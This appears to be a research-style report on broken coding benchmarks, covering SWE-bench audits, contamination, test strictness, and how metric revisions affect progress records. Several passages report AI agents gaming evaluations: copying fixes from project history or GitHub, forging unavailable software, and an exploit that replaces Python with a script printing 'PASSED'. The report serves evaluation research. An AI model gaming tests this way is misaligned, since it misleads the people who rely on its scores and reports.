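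They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the task description didn't mention. The other seven had various problems.

One example comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. A user asked for these diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the user's request. A patch can therefore draw the diagrams correctly and still fail with an import error before any test runs. In another task, the human fix for SymPy resolved three bug reports, and the tests cover all three even though the agent sees only one.

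The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose these tasks for being hard to pass, which made tasks with unfair tests much more likely to be included. If none of the other 362 tasks had a flaw, the share would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The true share is probably higher, since o3 could have passed some tasks by guessing or remembering what their unfair tests required. This selection would also miss most tests that are too lenient, because o3 would usually pass them.

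If all 82 tasks were impossible, no agent could honestly score more than 83.6%, and the best agents would already have been close to that limit. But OpenAI describes the tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable. Some models had solved a few of them, though in a suspicious way.

### Evidence that models had seen the answers

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that a model had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests for a change to Django require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

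OpenAI then looked for contamination in three models from different companies. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, human fix and tests, and let it prompt the three models for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced a human fix exactly from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview output a task's description and solution from the task's ID alone.

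GPT-5 knew the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaked answers, and staff read the examples OpenAI published. Those examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so nobody can calculate how much contamination raised the models' scores.

Contamination also makes strict tests less fair for comparing models. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass the pylint task, while an equally capable model that has never seen the fix will probably fail it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

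### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

The recommendation lasted less than five months. By July, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

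OpenAI had these 286 tasks reviewed in two ways. In the first, Codex-based agents repeatedly inspected each project's code, ran tests and studied the failed attempts before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task, forming an opinion from the description, the tests and the human fix before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI puts the overall share of broken tasks at about 30%.

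The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the two reviews agreed in 74% of cases. In OpenAI's account, the 74% is how often the engineers' choice of category for what was wrong with a task overlapped with the agents' choice.

The shares from this audit describe the whole public set, because the filter examined every task. They could be too low if the filter missed broken tasks, or too high because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, and reviewers who expect faults tend to find more. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how often the engineers called a sound task broken.

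OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- overly strict tests, which require implementation details that the description doesn't mention
- underspecified descriptions, which leave out behaviour that the tests check and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer
- low-coverage tests, which check so little that an incomplete patch can pass
- misleading descriptions, which point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests

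One task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, has a misleading description. The agent has to write code that prints entries in a table of contents. The description specifies the exact spacing and gives examples with one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the description exactly will fail.

Low-coverage tests can accept wrong patches, so SWE-bench Pro makes both kinds of error. The engineers chose low coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit, had already found this problem in February, just after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark. It examined 100 random tasks and reported that in many of them the tests barely checked the required functions. A task that accepts bad patches doesn't make up for one that rejects good ones,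 even if the two errors cancel out in the average.

### OpenAI's interests and Scale AI's revision

OpenAI had a commercial interest in both audits. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially open-source models, look better. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026) notes that the July audit came out in the same week as OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's previous model scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in one widely read index, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. However, OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, and in July it had to retract its own advice.

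Better evidence comes from Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro and had reason to defend it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presents a revised version from Scale AI and Reflection AI. They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), repairing 391 and discarding 89, which leaves 642.

The 66% is not comparable to OpenAI's 30%. In 247 of the 480 tasks, the main problem was in the grading software or the environment it ran in, and many of those repairs just stopped the software from running a whole project's tests when it needed only a few. In another 141 tasks, the main problem was that the instructions left out a requirement, and in 15 it was that they contradicted the tests. These two faults are the closest to OpenAI's main complaint, and the 156 tasks make up 21% of the benchmark. Dan and colleagues counted each task only under its main repair, so some of the other tasks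 may have had the same faults.

Strong agents are useful for finding such faults, because a weaker agent might never get far enough to reveal them. In another case that Dan and colleagues describe, the agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions seemed to say that the program should use the folder's name when an application's name is unreadable, so two agents reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample", because the human fix removes the ending. After Dan and colleagues added this rule to the instructions, all five systems they tried on the task solved it, though none had done so before.

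### Finding strict tests without running an agent

Expert reviews like these take a lot of time. The 23 engineers who checked the flags for Scale AI spent 404 hours on 200 tasks, or about two hours per task. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to find overly strict tests by giving a language model only the task description and the tests. The model has to judge whether the tests would accept every correct fix that competent developers might write if they knew the project but had seen neither the tests nor the original fix.

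Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each score every task from 1 to 4. A score of 1 or 2 means every reasonable fix would pass the tests. A 3 means the tests accept only one of several valid results, such as one exact wording of an error message. A 4 means the tests depend on how the programmer wrote the fix, for example on the name of a private function. Aggarwal and Hu flag a task only if both models give it at least 3.

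In one flagged task, a Django date-selection form crashes when someone submits an enormous year. According to the bug report, the form only has to stop crashing, but the test passes only if the form returns the exact text "0-0-0". Returning whatever the user submitted, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would be a reasonable fix, but it would fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu checked the judges against other evidence on 206 tasks. People had already identified overly strict tests in 112 of them, and the judges flagged 100 of these (89% recall). The other 94 seemed sound, because human annotators had found no problem and at least 90% of the leading agents had solved them with differing patches. The judges flagged four of those. So 96% of the 104 flags were right, but more than half of the tasks in this sample were flawed, and a larger share of flags will be false where flaws are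 rarer. The sample also left out borderline cases, which are probably harder to judge.

The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. The table compares their result for SWE-bench Pro with those of the other audits.

| Audit of SWE-bench Pro | What it counted | Tasks out of 731 | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Any serious flaw | 200 | 27% |
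| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Any serious flaw | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests stricter than the description | 258 | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | Unstated or contradicted requirements | 156 | 21% |

Aggarwal and Hu counted only one kind of flaw, but they found more flaws of that kind than either of OpenAI's reviews found of all kinds combined. Their judges couldn't see the project's code, which might show that an apparently arbitrary detail follows an existing convention. OpenAI's agents could look for such conventions. Aggarwal and Hu also had no SWE-bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so they couldn't measure how often the judges were wrong on that benchmark.

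### Loosening the tests and grading again

On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 highest-ranked agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks may also be harder, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the tests rejected good patches. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the flagged tasks' tests, removing only requirements that the task description did not specify. They accepted the rewritten tests if the original code still failed, the human fix passed, and patches that had passed before still passed.

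They then used the looser tests to regrade 2,186 patches that had failed the tests for the fix but broken nothing else, and 61% passed. Weakening any test would let some patches pass, so for comparison they also had the model loosen one requirement in tasks that neither judge had flagged. Only 29% of the failed patches for those tasks then passed.

This comparison also shows that loosening tests can let incorrect patches pass. Most of the extra passes on the unflagged tasks came from just five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read some of the patches and found that those for four of the five tasks fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The dropped requirement had covered that related case, so the original tests had correctly rejected these patches.

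Counting all the newly accepted patches on the flagged tasks would add 33 to 60 solved tasks (6.6 to 12 percentage points) to each of the 30 agents' results and change the rank of 28 agents, by up to ten places. Because every agent gains at least 6.6 points, overall scores change more than the gaps between agents, and the large changes in rank are partly due to how close the scores were. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit, because some of the accepted patches may be wrong. The model that rewrote the tests was also one of the two judges, so the fact that it loosened a flagged test is not independent evidence that the flag was right.

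### How the two errors change a score

Let p be the share of an agent's attempts that are really correct. Let a be the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong attempt, and b the chance that it rejects a correct one. The measured pass rate is then

m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

This is the same calculation as for METR's human reviewers, except that a now stands for false acceptance.

Suppose 40% of an agent's attempts are correct. If a loose test accepts 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 5% of correct ones, the measured success rate is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20, or 50%, which is 10 points too high. If a strict test accepts only 2% of wrong attempts but rejects 30% of correct ones, the measured rate is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.02, or 29.2%, which is about 11 points too low. The table shows the rates the same two tests would give for better agents.

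| True success rate | Loose test reports | Strict test reports |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 50% | 29.2% |
| 80% | 80% | 56.4% |
| 100% | 95% | 70% |

At a true rate of 80%, the loose test's score happens to be correct because the test accepts as many wrong attempts as it rejects correct ones. The strict test's error grows as the agent improves, and even a perfect agent can't score more than 70%. This helps explain why false rejection in SWE-bench became more important over time. Rejecting 30% of correct patches would have lowered scores by less than a point when models solved 2% of the tasks, but it would lower the score of a model that really solves 90% by 27 points.

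An evaluator who knows a and b can work backwards to the true rate:

p = (m − a) / (1 − a − b).

This gives (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 40%, for the loose test and (0.292 − 0.02) / 0.68, also 40%, for the strict test. The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by a number smaller than 1. If a and b add up to 1, the verifier accepts correct and wrong work at the same rate, and no formula can recover the true rate.

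The same correction works for any imperfect check, including the judges that looked for overly strict tests. They flagged 23.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They caught 89.3% of the tasks known to have overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the sound ones. If those error rates held for the whole benchmark, about 22.5% of its tasks would have overly strict tests ((0.234 − 0.043) / (0.893 − 0.043)), and about 86% of the flags would be right.

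To measure b, the share of correct programs that the tests reject, an evaluator needs correct programs written by people or agents that haven't seen the tests. The human fix doesn't help, because the tests were written to accept it. To measure a, the share of faulty programs that the tests accept, the evaluator can plant known faults in working programs and count how many still pass.

### Why gaming makes the correction unreliable

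Planted faults show how often a verifier accepts ordinary mistakes. An agent that games the tests makes different mistakes, chosen because they pass. Suppose an evaluator has measured a, the share of wrong attempts accepted, as 20% for the loose test. The agent then learns to write code that recognizes particular tests, and the loose test now accepts half of its wrong attempts. The true success rate is still 40%, but the measured rate rises to 68%, with 0.38 from correct attempts and 0.30 from wrong ones. The evaluator, still using 20%, calculates a "corrected" rate of (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 64%.

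Some exploits make the verifier accept any submission. Dan and colleagues wrote a program that leaves the project's code unchanged and replaces Python on the test machine with a script that prints "PASSED". It got full marks under the original version of SWE-bench Pro, which ran the tests on the machine the agent had just used. Stricter tests wouldn't have stopped this program, because the tests never ran. Dan and colleagues also caught real agents forging software that the agents couldn't download. These submissions passed on the agent's machine and failed on a clean one.

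The rate at which a verifier accepts wrong attempts, a, depends on both the verifier and the agent, so the evaluator has to measure it again when either one changes. The same is true of b, the rate at which the verifier rejects correct attempts, if some models have memorized the answers. Suppose two agents both succeed 40% of the time, and a strict test accepts 2% of wrong attempts. If the test rejects 30% of the first agent's correct patches but only 10% of the second's, because the second has memorized the names the test requires, they will score 29.2% and 37.2%. The second agent scores eight points higher without being a better programmer.

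### Stating the requirement

An evaluator who finds an overly strict test can state the missing requirement, accept other correct results, or remove the task. *Relic* (2026) proposes that a benchmark can hide its tests but should not hide its requirements. If the description asks for a program that reads all valid JSON, a common data format, the tests can use any valid JSON file. They can't fairly require a second format or an exact error message that the description doesn't mention.

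Scale AI's main remedy was to add the missing requirements to the instructions. Dan and colleagues described any behaviour that a hidden test checked, but not how the human fix achieved it, and they never changed a test to suit the instructions. For repairs that came from the engineers' review, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix wrote a solution from the new instructions. The team kept the repair only if that solution passed. This is a strong check that the instructions are sufficient, because the engineer couldn't fill gaps from knowledge of the answer.

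The instructions may give away part of the work. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) studies this problem for names in code. It recommends revealing a new name, where it belongs and how to call it only if the human fix defines the name and the tests use it, or the tests define it and the fix uses it. For a task in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, the agent would be told to write a function called `get_best_parsable_locale` in a certain file. A fuller hint, modelled on those in SWE-bench Pro, also specifies the command to run, the language settings to prefer and the error to raise. That hint is 13 times as long and leaves the agent much less to work out.

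On 131 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, this rule revealed an average of 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 for the broadest alternative. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 of the tasks with the shorter hints and between 92 and 95 with the longer ones. Each setup had only one run per task, so a difference of one to four tasks could easily be chance. Knowing the names would not have helped with the Django date form, where the problem was an arbitrary value.

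A higher score after an evaluator repairs a task's instructions could mean that the repair removed guesswork or that it gave away the answer, so someone has to read the new instructions. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses three models from different companies as reviewers. They see the hidden tests but not the human fix, and all three must agree that the instructions cover everything the tests require without dictating how the code works internally. This is cheaper than paying an engineer to solve the task, but a reviewer who has seen the tests may overlook a gap that would stop someone who hasn't.

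It would also be a mistake to state every requirement in the task description, because programmers learn many requirements from the surrounding code, and an evaluator may want to know whether an agent can do the same. *TestJack* (2026) counts a requirement as part of the task if it follows from the description together with the project's documented behaviour. By that standard, a test may require an exact error message if the project's documentation says how to word such messages.

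### Accepting equivalent results

If the owner doesn't care which of several results a program gives, the test should accept them all. For example, the verifier for the image library in the first section could compare the pixels and ignore the timestamp. This leaks no extra information to the agent.

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) asked agents to write programs that answer questions from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. The instructions said to use Eurostat's codes in the output, but the scorer required one unit to be written as "million euro" and rejected its official code, CP_MEUR. The scorer also required a label called "code" that the instructions never mentioned. As a result, programs that had found the right figures got no credit.

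Besides rescoring those answers, the study reports one run with the incomplete instructions and another for comparison, so readers can see the effect. It uses Eurostat's own list to decide which codes and unit names mean the same thing. This rule doesn't hold when a calculation changes the unit. For example, if a program calculates a percentage from figures in euros, the code for euros is no longer a correct answer. The scorer never treats percentages and percentage points as equivalent, since a rise from 10% to 12% is two percentage points but 20 percent.

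Every equivalence an evaluator allows may also admit some wrong answers. Aggarwal and Hu loosened one test in which a correct fix had to report a file path that named pylint. The new version accepted any absolute path containing that name, including `/tmp/pylint`, which would be wrong. They confirmed that good patches still passed and that the unfixed code still failed, but many partly wrong patches could also pass. An evaluator could reduce that risk by keeping a collection of patches with known faults and running every loosened test on them.

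### Removing the task

Dan and colleagues discarded some tasks instead of repairing them. Some had tests that checked incidental details of the human fix, and stating those details in the task description would have revealed the solution. Another 33 had tests that missed part of the required change, and the team's engineers were not writing new tests. In one of these, a patch could pass with a cache (a store of recent results) that never saved or returned anything.

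Removing a task avoids both leaks and loopholes, but it changes what the score measures. Suppose an agent can correctly solve 40 of 100 tasks, and 30 of the tasks have unfair tests. If those 30 are harder than average, the agent might solve 6 of them and 34 of the other 70. Once the evaluator removes the 30, the agent scores 49% (34 of 70) instead of 40%, even if every remaining test is perfect. A smaller benchmark also gives less precise results. On SWE-bench Pro V2, the best system solves 99.4% of the tasks, which leaves little room to compare the strongest agents.

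Evaluators can also mistake a hard task for an impossible one. No model fully rebuilt any program in the first ProgramBench results, and *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that none could have. But a score of zero could also mean that the tasks are just very difficult. The existence of a reference program doesn't show that they are possible, because the tests come from that program's own behaviour. A pass by a person or an agent with only the information that the benchmark provides would be stronger evidence. Dan and colleagues report that at least one leading model solved each of their 642 tasks, which is good evidence that those tasks are possible, though a model that remembers the original fix can sometimes pass an unfair test.

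## Changing a metric without losing the record of progress

When Scale AI changed or removed two thirds of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, old scores on the benchmark could no longer be compared with new ones. Any evaluator who repairs a metric has this problem. Even if the agents haven't changed, their scores may fall because the new rule is stricter, or rise because the evaluator removed the hardest tasks.

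### Poolside's jump on SWE-bench Pro

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, had to correct its use of SWE-bench Pro several times in spring 2026. One Monday its staff found that the score of Laguna M.1, a model in training, had jumped over the weekend to about 64%, which would have put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) gives the rise as 20%. This probably means percentage points, which would put the starting score at about 44% (or about 53% if the rise was relative). The model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, so the staff suspected gaming.

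The model had found the answers in its copies of the projects, which still contained their later history, including the fixes. Someone had reported this fault the year before, and Adams and colleagues also found it in several related benchmarks. They removed the later history and sent their repair to Scale AI and to the developers of Harbor, a program for running agent benchmarks.

They then read a sample of runs and found that agents also looked for the fixes on GitHub, which hosts the original projects. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the benchmark's own setup needed it and programmers have good reasons to read other projects' code there. The block still worked fairly well for the SWE-bench family, but some agents then searched web archives, other code hosts and sites that distribute libraries.

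Cutting off the internet altogether is practical for some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes runs with no network access and no later project history. Other benchmarks include tasks that need the internet, and Adams and colleagues point out that searching the web is part of what developers want agents to do.

Some searches are also hard to classify. In a Terminal-Bench task about rendering images, an agent found a small published program that had inspired the task but was not its solution. Adams and colleagues don't dismiss this as cheating, since relating a new problem to a solved one is an important part of programming.

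Telling the model not to use online solutions or the project's history reduced the gaming but did not end it. Poolside is now building model judges to detect the kinds of gaming it knows about, and has people read samples of runs to look for new kinds. Adams and colleagues don't report the model's score after the repairs, so we can't tell how much of the jump came from the leaks.

### What a sudden jump can show

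A jump of 20 points is too large to be luck, because two equally good models that each solve about half of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks would rarely differ by more than 5 points. A large general improvement in programming was also unlikely, because it should have raised scores on the other benchmarks too. Someone had to read the runs to find the cause.

A suspicious result can also be genuine. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that leaving out public tasks lowered the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the difference came from a few public research tasks that the previous model had mostly failed. This looked like memorization, but Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign that the model remembered them, and the model also did well on other tasks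 of the same type. METR concluded that the scores seemed legitimate and that a handful of tasks can change the estimate a lot.

Scores can be inflated without showing a jump, because a leak that agents have exploited from the start raises every score in the series. Jain, who works at Cursor, estimated this effect on SWE-bench Pro by running the same two models before and after closing the leaks. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. One leading model scored 21.48 points lower on *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the benchmark by researchers in China.

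Jain also used an agent to read the run records and found that Opus had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. Those tasks account for about 55 of its 87 points, yet its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer look anything up. If closing the leaks had no other effect, Opus could solve about three quarters of those looked-up tasks without the answer. Scoring them all as zero would have given it 32%, which badly understates what it can do.

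The gap between the two models also grew from 12 points to 19, so subtracting the same amount from every old score would not have corrected the series.

### How Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index, which averages three benchmarks. The first version, in May 2026, included a set of hard SWE-bench Pro tasks, which the company replaced in June with DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems from the data company Datacurve. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that DeepSWE gives agents shorter instructions than SWE-bench Pro and uses private code to keep the answers out of training data. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve had also found Claude reading fixes in SWE-bench Pro's project history, the same leak that Poolside found.

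Datacurve's own launch table put GPT-5.5 first. AI CERTs' *DeepSWE's Shakeup* gives GPT-5.4 56% and Claude Opus 54%, and describes such gaps as stark on DeepSWE and invisible on SWE-bench Pro. But on 113 problems, two percentage points is about two problems, which could easily be chance. These are also DeepSWE rankings, not rankings in the Coding Agent Index, where DeepSWE made up only a third of the score. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records the swap without giving a reason for it or the rankings before and after, so readers can't tell from it which agents moved because of the new benchmark.

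Artificial Analysis kept changing the index. In October, it replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition that grades a change by whether a maintainer would merge it. Terminal-Bench went from version 2.0 to 4.1. In July, Artificial Analysis switched the third benchmark, in which agents answer questions about a codebase, to pass-or-fail scoring. Each question has about ten criteria, and an answer that misses one now earns nothing.

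By November the index was at version 2.1, its eighth version in about six months, and all three of its parts had changed since May. Each change may have been an improvement, and Artificial Analysis lists them all with their months. But a score of 50 in May can be compared with a score of 50 in November only through agents that the company scored under both versions.

### METR's revisions of the time horizon

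METR kept a better record of its changes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes how METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January and moved to different software for running them. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The tasks it removed or changed were generally confusing, easy to game or wrongly scored. The suite was also running short of tasks that were hard enough for models, so METR raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

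New tasks require new runs, and METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had never been near the top. Very old ones such as GPT-2 would have needed major changes to the harness. METR published old and new values side by side, including these:

| Model | Time horizon, old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
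|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The change of suite lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so progress looks faster. Comparing the two suites only on Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have missed this, because its estimate hardly changed. The doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although METR used slightly different sets of models for the two figures. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty.

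To calculate the trend since 2019, METR combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with its new estimates for later models. The doubling time stayed at 196 days. The agreement between the old and new series is weaker than it looks because they share their first three points.

METR also tested the new software separately by running five models on the old tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. All the differences were within the error margins, and three models run on the new tasks scored almost the same in both systems. This test let METR attribute most of the revision to the change in tasks and to random noise, rather than to the new software.

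The correction in March was to the calculation. METR models the chance that an agent completes a task as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR looks for the h and β that fit the results best, but its software had also penalized large values of β, which made every curve too flat. For the strongest models, the suite has few tasks long enough to show where success drops below half, and the flatter curve crossed 50% too late. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This fix needed no new runs, so METR could compare the old and corrected values for every model.

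The error was small next to the other uncertainties. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, and it found that other reasonable curves would lower recent horizons by up to 35%. In one test, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the curve could now be steeper. A revised number can evidently move in the wrong direction for reasons unrelated to the agent.

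METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page provides estimates from both suites and a dated list of updates. Since May it has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable because the tasks are too short to measure them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a further revision in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing an evaluation that METR's staff then judge. These changes should allow METR to measure longer time horizons, but a success judged by a person is not the same kind of result as a passed test, so the new series will need to include models that were also measured in the old one.

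### Scoring the same work under both rules

Suppose an evaluator gives agent A a score of 60 out of 100, then adopts a stricter verifier, under which a later agent, B, scores 54. A chart of the two published scores shows a fall of 6 points. But the evaluator saved A's programs, and they score only 45 under the new verifier, so B is 9 points better than A. The apparent fall combines a 15-point drop from the change of verifier with a 9-point gain from the change of agent.

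The evaluator should also score B's programs with the old verifier. Suppose they get 58.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent A | 60 | 45 |
| Agent B | 58 | 54 |
| Change from A to B | −2 | +9 |

The two series now disagree about whether there has been any progress, because the stricter rule lowers A's score by 15 points and B's by only 4. To resolve this, an evaluator has to read the programs that A lost credit for. If they are full of stubs and stored answers, the old rule was hiding real progress. If they are correct but lack a detail that the new tests happen to require, the 9-point gain may reflect the tests more than any improvement in B. An evaluator who published only the new series would not see the disagreement that makes this check necessary.

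This comparison is possible only if the agents' work was saved. SWE-bench keeps all official submissions to its leaderboard in a public repository. According to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, each submission includes the model's patches, a record of its reasoning, and the test logs. This archive let Yu and colleagues correct the results of 45 agents without rerunning them.

Saved programs are not always enough, however. What the evaluator has to repeat depends on what changed:

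| What changed | What to repeat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation | Recalculate from stored results | METR's March correction |
| The verifier | Rescore the saved programs | Terminal-Bench 4.1 in the Coding Agent Index |
| The tasks, the instructions or what the agent can reach | Run the agents again | METR's January suite, or closing the leaks in SWE-bench Pro |

Rescoring would not have helped Poolside, for example, because a fix copied from the project's history is correct and will pass any fair test. Poolside had to either run the model again without access to the history or read the records to find out which fixes the model had copied.

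The move to Terminal-Bench 4.1 in November kept the same 66 tasks and instructions but introduced verifiers that were harder to game and rejected fewer valid solutions. Artificial Analysis rescored existing attempts by running the new verifiers on their saved output. It kept the old score when the new verifier could not grade an attempt, or when the difference was only due to variation between runs of the verifier. This seems reasonable, but the results mix scores from the old and new verifiers, and it would help to know how many attempts kept their old scores.

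Rerunning agents costs more, so evaluators usually rerun only a few to connect the old series to the new. When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organization, moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, it went further. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* charts models back to GPT-4o in a single setup, which CAIS first checked by reproducing the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. METR's results suggest including both weak and strong agents in the overlap, since the change of suite affected them in opposite directions.

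The evaluator should save every submission, number each version of the metric, score the same work under the old and new versions, and publish both series with the reason for the change. The version number should change whenever a score could change without any change in the agent, as with a new judge model, a longer time limit or a new version of a tool on the test machine. If an old agent is no longer available, the evaluator can leave its score in the old series and mark the break, which is more honest than converting the score with a factor taken from other agents.

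### Why hidden tests wear out

Hidden tests can lose their value even if nobody sees them. Developers learn a little about the tests from each score they receive, and if they use the score to decide what to try next, their later programs begin to fit those particular tests. *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (Lin, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the basic difficulty of public leaderboards, where everyone sees each result before making the next submission.

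An extreme case shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the hidden set consists of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits 100 sheets of random answers. Each scores about 50%, and the luckiest probably scores about 54%. The contestant then reverses all the answers on every sheet that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer to each question across the 100 sheets. The combined sheet will score about 60% on the hidden set, but would still score about 50% on new questions.

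If k submissions are chosen without using one another's results, the amount by which luck inflates the best score grows roughly as √(log k / n), where n is the number of tests. If each submission can use the earlier results, the inflation can grow as √(k/n), which is much faster. Developers of coding agents do not submit random answers, but a team that tries a hundred prompts and keeps each change that raises the hidden score is also using earlier results to choose later submissions.

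*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to slow this down by comparing the visible and hidden scores. If the two roughly agree, the developer sees only the visible score and learns almost nothing about the hidden tests. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer sees the hidden score with random noise added. For a given accuracy, the number of hidden tests needed grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and roughly with the square root of the number of times the two scores disagree. Four times as many tests would therefore allow about 16 times as many disagreements.

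This works when the visible and hidden tests are of the same kind. In SpecBench, the hidden tests combine features and the visible ones don't, so the two scores would disagree on nearly every submission and the allowance would soon run out.

Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method for leaderboards in *The Ladder*. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the developer's best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a margin of 1 point and a best score of 62, a submission that scores 62.6 changes nothing, while one that scores 63.4 appears as 63. Small lucky gains are therefore no use as hints. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best score is then very likely to be at most a constant times

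(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

For 1,000 tests and 100 submissions, this expression is about 0.23, ignoring the constant. With 10,000 submissions it rises only to 0.25. For a leaderboard that reports every score exactly, the corresponding expression, √(k/n), rises from 0.32 to more than 3, which is no guarantee for a score between 0 and 1.

A 23-point margin of error would be useless on a real benchmark. The formula is more useful for showing how the error grows. Under the Ladder, the error depends much less on the number of submissions than on the number of tests. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), which simplifies the method, proves that the number of tests needed grows with the cube of the precision, so halving the error takes eight times as many tests.

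Both proofs assume that the tests are independent samples of whatever the evaluator wants to measure, and tests for a single program rarely are. The Ladder also hides small improvements and all regressions, which a team would want to see. For an agent project, the simplest way to apply these results may be to use the hidden tests rarely, report only the total, and count how often anyone looks at it.

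### Rotation, secrecy and outside scrutiny

Regularly replacing the hidden tests keeps them from becoming less reliable with repeated use, but scores from different sets can't be compared directly. An evaluator can link each set to the next by keeping some of its tests, as METR did in January when it left about 100 of its original 170 tasks unchanged. The retained tests still become less reliable, so if agents improve on them but not on the new tests, comparisons based on the retained tests overstate progress.

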